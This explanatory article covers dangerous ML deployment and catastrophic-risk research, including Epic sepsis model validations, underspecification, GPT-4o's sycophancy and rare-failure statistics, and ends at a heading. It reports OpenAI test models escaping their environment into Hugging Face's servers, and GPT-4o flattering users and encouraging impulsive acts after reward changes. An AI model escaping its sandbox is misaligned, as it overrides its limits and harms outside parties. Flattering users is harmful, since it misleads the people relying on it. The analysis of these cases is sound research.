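# Dangerous Deployment of Machine Learning Systems and Its Relation to Catastrophic-Risk Research

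## What is a dangerous deployment, and what is a catastrophic risk?

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data. Deploying one means using it where its outputs affect real people or systems, and the deployment is dangerous when a single error can cause death, serious injury or very large loss. Researchers call such places high-stakes settings, and they include hospital wards, public roads and military command centres. Safety engineers have long studied how accidents happen there. A separate group of scholars studies catastrophic and existential risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or the loss of humanity's future, and many of them count advanced AI among the possible causes. The two groups now use many of the same terms, but it is less clear that they study the same subject, since a car that misreads a stop sign and an AI system that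 escapes human control may have little in common beyond the way people built them.

### Behaviour learned from data

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. A dose calculator might contain a line that rejects any dose above a fixed limit, and an engineer who doubts the limit can find the line and change it. In machine learning, developers start with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which together turn an input into an output. They feed in examples, measure how far the outputs fall from the ones they want, and run an algorithm that shifts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Repeating this many times is called training, and it produces a model. The developers then evaluate the model, usually by testing it on examples they kept out of training, and deploy it if the results satisfy them.

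*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explains why this makes safety work difficult. The rule behind a given error isn't written in any line of code, so engineers struggle to find the cause, and a short patch will not make the model free of errors. A model also can't be divided into modules that engineers could check one at a time. Developers train and test it on individual cases, so a good score is much weaker evidence about cases they didn't try. Many cases can remain untested. A stop sign, for example, may be tilted or half hidden, or it may appear on a shirt or the side of a bus, where a driver should ignore it.

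*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes racing drones whose controllers had learned to fly by trial and error. The drones beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track, the human champions won easily. Nothing in the drones had broken, but the course now differed from the one they had learned on. Researchers call this kind of difference a distribution shift.

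### Risk and its parts

*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) adopts the International Organization for Standardization's definition of risk as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the event's probability by its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million then carries the same risk as a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000. The product is useful for comparing dangers, but not for working out what to do about them.

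For that purpose safety engineers split risk differently. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm when conditions around it are unfavourable. Exposure means the people and things that the hazard can reach, and vulnerability is how badly it harms them when it does. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write the relation as

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

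and add that the multiplication sign stands only for interaction, so nobody should expect to plug in measured values. The use of the formula is that each term points to a different remedy. The owners of a chemical plant can switch to less dangerous chemicals, which reduces the hazard. They can build far from towns, which reduces exposure, or give workers protective clothing, which reduces vulnerability.

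Suppose a language model handles 200 medical notes a day and makes a serious mistake in one of every thousand, such as writing 50 milligrams where the note has 5. (The figures are invented.) On average, it makes one such mistake every five days. If the model summarises the notes for a clerk who files them, the wrong figure sits in a summary beside the original note, and in most cases no one is harmed. If the same model uses the notes to order drugs for a ward, the wrong figure becomes an order. If one wrong order in twenty would seriously injure the patient who received it, and nobody intervenes, the ward should expect one serious injury every 100 days. A pharmacist who stopped nine wrong orders in ten would reduce that to one every 1,000 days.

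The same model can do more or less harm depending on whom its errors can reach and how much those people can withstand. Tan and colleagues call this application risk, and their example is a program that scores essays. A slightly inaccurate score does little damage as feedback on ungraded homework, more in a school's marking, and still more in a national exam that decides who may study what. They also consider how many people are affected, how varied the system's surroundings are, and whether people can refuse to deal with it.

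The model matters as well as the use. A model that erred once in a million documents would reduce the ward's rate of serious injury without checking to about one in 270 years. Because danger depends on both the model and its use, it is hard to legislate for, since lawmakers need something definite to attach duties to. The draft of the European Union's AI Act that Tan and colleagues reviewed sorted systems mainly by application, which captures the use better than the model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, sorts them by the computing power used in training, which better captures the model. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from a database of AI legislation.

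### Where testing ends and deployment begins

Deployment here includes use inside the company that built the system, though many people would reserve the word for public release, and some laws do. Companies use their models well before customers see them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Anthropic's staff were using versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the last stages of its training. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively to the organisation that develops it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first.

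Internal use can also be riskier than external use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models in-house. These versions comply with any request, and companies may let them change code or launch training runs. This puts the company's own computers and the models it builds next at risk, even though no customer is exposed.

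It is often hard to say when testing a model stops and using it begins. A product launch has a date, but an engineer inside a company may try out a model, find it useful, connect it to more tools, and depend on it some months later without anyone having decided to deploy it. Kwon and Casper describe this gradual shift from experiment to reliance and find that current and proposed laws handle it poorly. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A separate provision requires developers to address the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively". Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, a model counts as deployed only once someone outside the developer's custody has access to it.

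European law is less clear about internal deployment. The AI Act applies to companies that put a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". It exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service, as well as systems that companies build and use solely for scientific research. Pistillo calls the coverage of internal deployment an open question but thinks the Act could well apply to it, with exceptions for work done before internal deployment and, narrowly, for scientific research. Kwon and Casper lean toward the same view.

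Exempting testing is sensible because developers need to find faults before anybody relies on a system, and they would have a reason to run fewer experiments if each one brought the full set of legal duties. The exemption assumes, however, that a test stays inside its test environment. In 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke out of theirs and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Hugging Face was affected even though OpenAI had not released the models. A definition based on effects on real systems handles such a case better than one based on the developer's intentions, but it may leave the developer to learn only afterwards whether its test counted as a deployment.

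### From one patient to everyone

An incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. The wrong dose on the ward is an incident if the patient receives it and is harmed, and a near miss if the pharmacist catches it. Either way, the event is confined to one patient or one ward, or perhaps one hospital if the same model orders drugs on every floor.

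Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or the breakdown of essential systems, such as a power grid. The number of casualties that counts as "mass" is a matter of convention. One law, SB 53, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. To count under the law, the risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm.

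Numbers alone do not suffice, because the statute also has a list of causes. The model must have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

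Under these conditions, a dosing model that killed 60 patients over a year, one at a time, would not count, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. Even 60 deaths in one afternoon would probably not count, because an accidental dosing error matches none of the listed causes. California's legislators combined a death toll on the scale of an air disaster with a list of causes drawn from worries about advanced AI. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, has the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

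The legal threshold is low for a catastrophe. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people within five months, and Hendrycks and colleagues trace them to design shortcuts that Boeing took to keep pace with competitors. The crashes were disasters for the families and the company, but they did not disrupt most of the world, as a global catastrophe would. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An existential catastrophe differs from other catastrophes in whether humanity can recover, as well as in the number of deaths. Survivors of a war or a pandemic can rebuild and change their habits, but an existential catastrophe leaves either no survivors or survivors who cannot recover what was lost.

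### Two research traditions

Risk assessment developed in industries where failures can kill people. Tan and colleagues mention nuclear power stations, civil aviation, the transport of hazardous materials and civil engineering, and Stix and colleagues add new medical devices as another field AI companies could learn from. People in these fields learned much of what they know from accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues quote a saying from aviation that its regulations "are written in blood". They also cite Frola and Miller, who found in a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense that about three quarters of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development.

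The study of global catastrophe started instead with events too destructive to learn about by trial and error, most obviously nuclear war. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper that did much to popularize the term "existential risk", and later writers in this tradition paid growing attention to AI. Because they had few accidents to investigate, they worked from scenarios and arguments. Hendrycks and Mazeika complained in 2022 that research on existential risk from AI still relied on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis".

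*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* brought the two together in a research agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues named four problems:

| Problem | Aim |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand hazards such as rare events and deliberate attacks |
| Monitoring | Identify hazards, including misuse and hidden abilities of a model |
| Alignment | Steer systems towards what people value |
| External safety | Reduce deployment hazards |

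"Deployment hazards" here means only dangers in a system's surroundings. The agenda addresses two of them, weak computer security and poor decisions by the institutions in charge. It draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, which are reliable but became especially unsafe during the Cold War because of misunderstanding and political turmoil.

In the same agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues expected that safety methods for software would not carry over to machine learning, just as methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to the new problems of software. This argument rests on one precedent and concerns particular methods. General principles, such as giving a system no more access than its task requires, may carry over better.

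In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the risk formula to existential risk and assigned each branch of research to a term in it. Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability, while work on institutions and safety culture affects all three. The formula fits loosely in places. In the hospital example, "vulnerability" refers to the patient, but robustness research reduces the vulnerability of the AI system itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika also rejected tracing each accident to a single root cause. Commercial pressure or a weak safety culture may contribute to many failures without being the immediate cause of any of them, and the 737 MAX fits that description well.

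The formula works least well for permanent harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika extend it by dividing risk by the "ability to cope", or the capacity to recover from an accident. For an existential catastrophe that capacity is zero, so they conclude that the risk is infinite. This may fairly express how much is at stake, but it doesn't help in choosing between precautions, because a tenth of an infinite risk is still infinite.

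Their other tool is more practical. They count reliability in nines: a system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* nines, where

$$k = -\log_{10}(1 - p)$$

so 90 per cent reliability is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. In many settings there comes a point at which further nines are not worth their price. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no such point exists for existential risk. Suppose that a catastrophe strikes at random, with a constant chance of 1 per cent a year. The average wait is then about 100 years. One more nine cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent a year and lengthens the wait to about 1,000 years, and the next nine multiplies it by ten again. The calculation needs a yearly probability to start from. An airline can estimate one from its record of flights and crashes, but for a catastrophe that has never happened there is no such record.

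## Why do models that pass their tests fail in use?

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so researchers can check a medical model's predictions against those records. They have done this several times for the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system used in hundreds of US hospitals. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and about a third of the people who die in US hospitals have it. Antibiotics and fluids work best early, when doctors often can't yet tell whether a patient has sepsis or something milder.

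In 2018, Epic Systems released a sepsis prediction model that runs inside the patient-record software it sells. Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic built and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company's documents and results it published with some of its customers put the area under the curve at 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

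The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of sepsis cases that the model catches against the share of other patients for whom it raises a false alarm.

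### The Michigan validation

The first independent check came three years after the release. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, went through 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The area under the curve was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the one Michigan had adopted, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

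| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, here 843 of 2,552, or 33 per cent. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83 per cent. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 843 of 6,971, or 12 per cent, so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

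A specificity of 83 per cent sounds respectable, and it may seem odd that it goes with so many false alarms. The reason is that sepsis is uncommon. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who develop it, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}$$

At Michigan, patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it 14 to 1, so even a modest error rate among patients without sepsis produced far more false alerts than correct ones. A model with the same specificity that caught every case would still have been wrong in seven alerts out of ten.

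The table also shows how little a doctor learned from an alert. Before looking at the score, the doctor could put the chance of sepsis at 6.6 per cent, the hospital average. An alert raised that to 12 per cent, while the absence of one lowered it only to 5.4 per cent, too small a drop to be reassuring.

### What the model had learned

Part of the problem was the label, the answer that developers give a model for each training example. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained why in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them that way, although billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict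 when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and those cases were labelled wrongly too.

Developers often train models on a substitute for what they care about, because the thing itself is hard to record. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to identify patients who needed extra care, which was trained to predict future costs. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had poorer access to treatment, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Testing its predictions against actual costs could not have exposed this fault, because it predicted costs as its developers had intended.

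The sepsis model also had antibiotic orders among its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order mostly repeats the doctor's own suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has slipped into the question. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They scored the same model three times and changed only which of its predictions they counted:

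| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A "sign" was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a substance that often builds up in sepsis. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria. The model ranked patients no better than chance during the period when a warning could have given clinicians new information.

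Some of this fall occurs because the record holds less data early in a stay (a median of 22 clinical orders at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when patients met the criteria), and any model would do worse with less data. To separate this effect from that of Epic's reliance on clinicians' behaviour, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no clinicians' orders in it. Its area under the curve fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The scarcity of early data seems to account for a good part of the drop, and Epic's reliance on clinicians' behaviour for some of the rest. The simple model also did about as well as the commercial one.

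A later study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). This is likely because very ill patients have abnormal readings for many reasons, which makes sepsis harder to pick out. Epic had developed the model on data from three health organisations, not including Michigan.

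### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 study used a "hypothetical" configuration. The company told Jercich that the threshold was low, which suited a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It said each hospital should tune the model before relying on it. But Kamran and colleagues report that a committee at Michigan had chosen the threshold for the hospital's real alerts, and that it lay within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Raising it would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, as Epic acknowledged. The area under the curve, 0.63, is calculated across all thresholds, so a different threshold could not have improved it.

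The company also pointed to 183 patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. The model might have helped these patients, and 183 is not a trivial number for one hospital system in under a year. Finding them would have meant responding to 6,971 alerts, about 38 for each patient.

Epic had a stronger argument about definitions. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that sepsis has no single accepted definition and that the current international standard, Sepsis-3, did not exist when Epic developed its first model. Singh agreed that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms, and the model may well have scored 0.76 or more by the company's definition. The Michigan researchers disputed whether that definition measured anything a hospital needed. They had the better case, since a warning that arrives after the doctor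 has acted is of little use to the patient.

### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It follows the Sepsis-3 definition, uses a more flexible algorithm, and lets each hospital adjust the model's parameters to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

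| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model beat version 1 at every site and on every measure. In the same encounters, version 1 had an area under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84, so at one or more sites it ranked patients about as well as Epic originally reported. Performance still depended heavily on the hospital. A threshold of 37 suited Emory, in Atlanta, but would have missed many more cases at Michigan, where even a threshold of 14 missed 40 per cent.

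MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the highest area under the curve of any site, 0.92, and one in five of its alerts was right. Oregon's area under the curve was only 0.85, but one in four of its alerts was right. Sepsis was more than three times as common at Oregon, and positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, rises with prevalence if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A buyer who compared only the areas under the curve would wrongly expect MetroHealth's alerts to be more trustworthy.

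These results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without having had a blood count. The researchers left them out, following Epic's guidance, because the model isn't reliable in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60 per cent of the rest, it gave a usable warning in only about 42 per cent of all cases there.

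Results also depend on what counts as one prediction. A patient who stays a week receives hundreds of scores. The usual method uses only each patient's highest score, but nurses deal with alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Version 2 had an area under the curve of 0.86 when scored by patient but 0.62 when scored by prediction, with 24 false alerts for each true one. In a simulation that muted further alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do, the prediction-level area fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

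Wong, Currey and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the two methods. When they scored each prediction separately over the next 12 hours, the areas under the curve were still 0.75 to 0.85, though staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. The Boston hospitals ran the model without local adjustment, and Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, which may be a harder test. In both studies, most alerts were false.

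According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025. More than 100 were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan results and three years after version 2 became available.

### Do the alerts save lives?

A model can rank patients well without helping any of them, if doctors would have acted anyway or don't respond to its alerts. A mediocre model might still do some good if its alerts make staff look at a patient again. To find out whether a model helps, researchers have to measure what happens to patients.

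The most encouraging evidence comes from a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams, Henry and colleagues studied it at five hospitals in 2022. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) summarises their study of 6,877 patients with sepsis. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a mortality rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The relative reduction was 18.7 per cent, which implies mortality rates of roughly 14.3 and 17.6 per cent.

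This would be a large benefit if the alert had caused it, but nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or slow response. Clinicians decided how soon to respond, and their reasons may also have affected survival. A ward with enough nurses probably answers alerts faster and also gives better care otherwise. A patient with textbook symptoms is easier to diagnose and perhaps easier to treat than one whose sepsis is obscured by another disease. The comparison could also understate the benefit if clinicians treated the sickest patients first. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that the researchers measured. And because the study compared quick and slow responses to an alert, it doesn't show what would have happened without one. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality, which overstates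 what its design can show.

The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the group with machine learning alerts received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60 per cent under standard care. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured any effect on care or patients; the other eight measured only accuracy.

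Epic also cites patient outcomes to defend its sepsis model. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, a spokesperson cited published work from other hospitals that linked the first model to 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis and to antibiotics being given about 40 minutes sooner. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. The workflow around the alert probably matters a good deal, including whether staff trust the alert too much or have learned to ignore it.

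### When the data change

A test on examples held out of training shows only how a model does on more data of the same kind. Let *x* stand for a model's input, such as a patient's readings, and *y* for the outcome, such as sepsis. Their joint distribution factors as

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

and distribution shift can enter through either factor. $P(x)$ changes when a hospital starts to admit older patients or buys a different scanner. $P(y \mid x)$ changes when the same readings come to mean something else. A change in $P(x)$ may do little harm if the model has learned the true relation between readings and disease. A change in $P(y \mid x)$ makes that relation itself out of date.

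COVID-19 probably changed both. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of alerts from the first version before and after the pandemic reached the hospitals. Within about three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Total alerts rose by 43 per cent, even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020.

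The researchers did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were false. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, which would by itself raise the share of alerts. But even an alert that correctly detected severe illness could prompt the wrong treatment in a patient with a virus, because hospitals had built their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis. The model had not changed between February and April, but its earlier test results came from a different population.

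A change of equipment can also make a model fail. Mirugwe describes a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that caught 87 per cent of cases in validation. In public clinics in northern India it caught 60 to 80 per cent, and its specificity fell as low as 14 per cent, so it raised a false alarm for most healthy people. It did worse partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer pictures than those in the validation set.

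### Equal scores, different models

The model that scores best on the usual test may do worse than the others elsewhere, and distribution shift alone doesn't explain why. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google described another cause in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but differ in ways that matter in use. Something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set the model's initial weights, determines which of these models the process produces.

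One of their illustrations comes from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day at the start and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, cases grow at a daily rate of about

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

so the early data pin down this difference but not the two numbers behind it. Take two invented settings. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 5$, the growth rate is $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$, it is $0.15 - 0.05$, again 0.1. A forecaster with a few weeks of case counts cannot tell the two apart. The later course depends on the product $R = \beta D$, which is 1.5 in one setting and 3 in the other, and the share of the population infected at the peak is

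$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}$$

This gives about 6 per cent for one and 30 per cent for the other. Both fit the available data equally well, and a hospital that planned for 6 per cent could face five times as many infected people as it expected.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers in the same way except for the random starting point. Their accuracy was almost identical on the standard test but varied much more on pixelated versions of the images, and the standard scores didn't indicate which classifiers would do well on those. The researchers found similar differences among models for detecting eye disease when the images came from a type of camera not used in training.

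The researchers also examined models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. These models can rely on the patient's physiology or on staff habits, such as which tests they order and when. When the researchers changed the timing of the records and removed some of the tests, models that had previously scored alike began to disagree about individual patients. A model might therefore have learned the ward's routine when its developer wanted it to learn about the disease, and the standard test would not have revealed this.

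The remedy is a stress test, in which developers deliberately change things that shouldn't matter and see which models still perform well. This works only for changes that someone has thought of. It also wouldn't have been enough for the first version of the Epic model, whose main fault was the label it was trained to predict. A better test can find the good models that an underspecified training process may produce, but matching a wrong label more closely doesn't make a model better for the patient.

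### The GPT-4o update

The same problem is harder with large language models, because no single number measures how good an answer is. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. A few days later it published *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account of the episode, though outsiders cannot fully check it.

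OpenAI adjusts such a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal drawn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

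A thumbs-up serves as a proxy for a helpful answer, much as a billing code did for sepsis. Both are easy to collect and usually accurate. But a user who is about to stop taking a necessary medicine may give a thumbs-up to an unhelpful answer that praises the decision.

The update passed the checks OpenAI relied on most. Results looked good on its automated evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and general conversation. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The company's safety evaluations dealt mainly with harm from malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

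The warnings came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model at length before OpenAI releases it, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

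No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but it had not made any of this a condition for release. The A/B test used real users' questions, which closely matched the inputs of the full release, so distribution shift was not the main cause. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and sycophancy improves a model's score on that measure. A larger A/B test would have given the same result with more confidence, although running more trials helps a great deal when a failure is merely rare.

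OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, whereas Epic's customers have to make the change hospital by hospital.

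OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. The new evaluations should catch another sycophantic model. But OpenAI would still depend on testers to notice faults that nobody has thought to measure, and on managers willing to delay a release because of them.

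## How can failures too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

GPT-4o's sycophancy showed up in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI missed it because no test measured it. Other failures don't appear in testing because they are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A developer who tries 1,000 queries has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous answer. By the time users have sent 10 million queries, the chatbot will have given ten dangerous answers on average, and the chance that it has given none is about one in 22,000.

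If each query fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

so a failure that is negligible in a test can be almost certain in a large deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put a typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions of queries a day in use. Developers can't run tests of that size before release, so they have to estimate rare failures from indirect evidence.

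### What a clean record proves

The simplest evidence is a record of use without failures. Suppose a system has gone through $n$ trials and has not failed once. Its failure probability $p$ may still be above zero, and the question is how large it could plausibly be. For any given $p$, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out values of $p$ that would have given the clean record less than a 5 per cent chance, so the largest value they still accept satisfies

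$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 queries produce no failures, the rule of three lets a developer say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. But a rate just under that limit would produce almost 30,000 failures in 10 million queries.

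In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, did this kind of calculation for driverless cars. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on their work. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless car would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no deadlier than a human driver. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

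Some comparisons need far more driving than this. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock put the distance at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before self-driving cars go on sale.

The calculation uses only the car's mileage. A later reply to the RAND report on an engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that nobody would build such a vehicle without taking many precautions, so engineers already have some confidence in it before it drives a mile. The useful question is then how much driving adds to that confidence.

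Estimates of rare failures can depend heavily on what people believed before testing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new car is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as deadly, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. The chance of a record this clean is about 90 per cent for the safer car and about 11 per cent for the deadlier one. Engineers who began with a 10 per cent chance that the car was the deadlier one should now put it at about 1 per cent, while sceptics who began at 50 per cent should put it at 11 per cent. Both groups have reasoned correctly from the same miles, so they need another kind of evidence, such as inspections of the design, to find out whose initial estimate was better.

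### Waymo's 271 million miles

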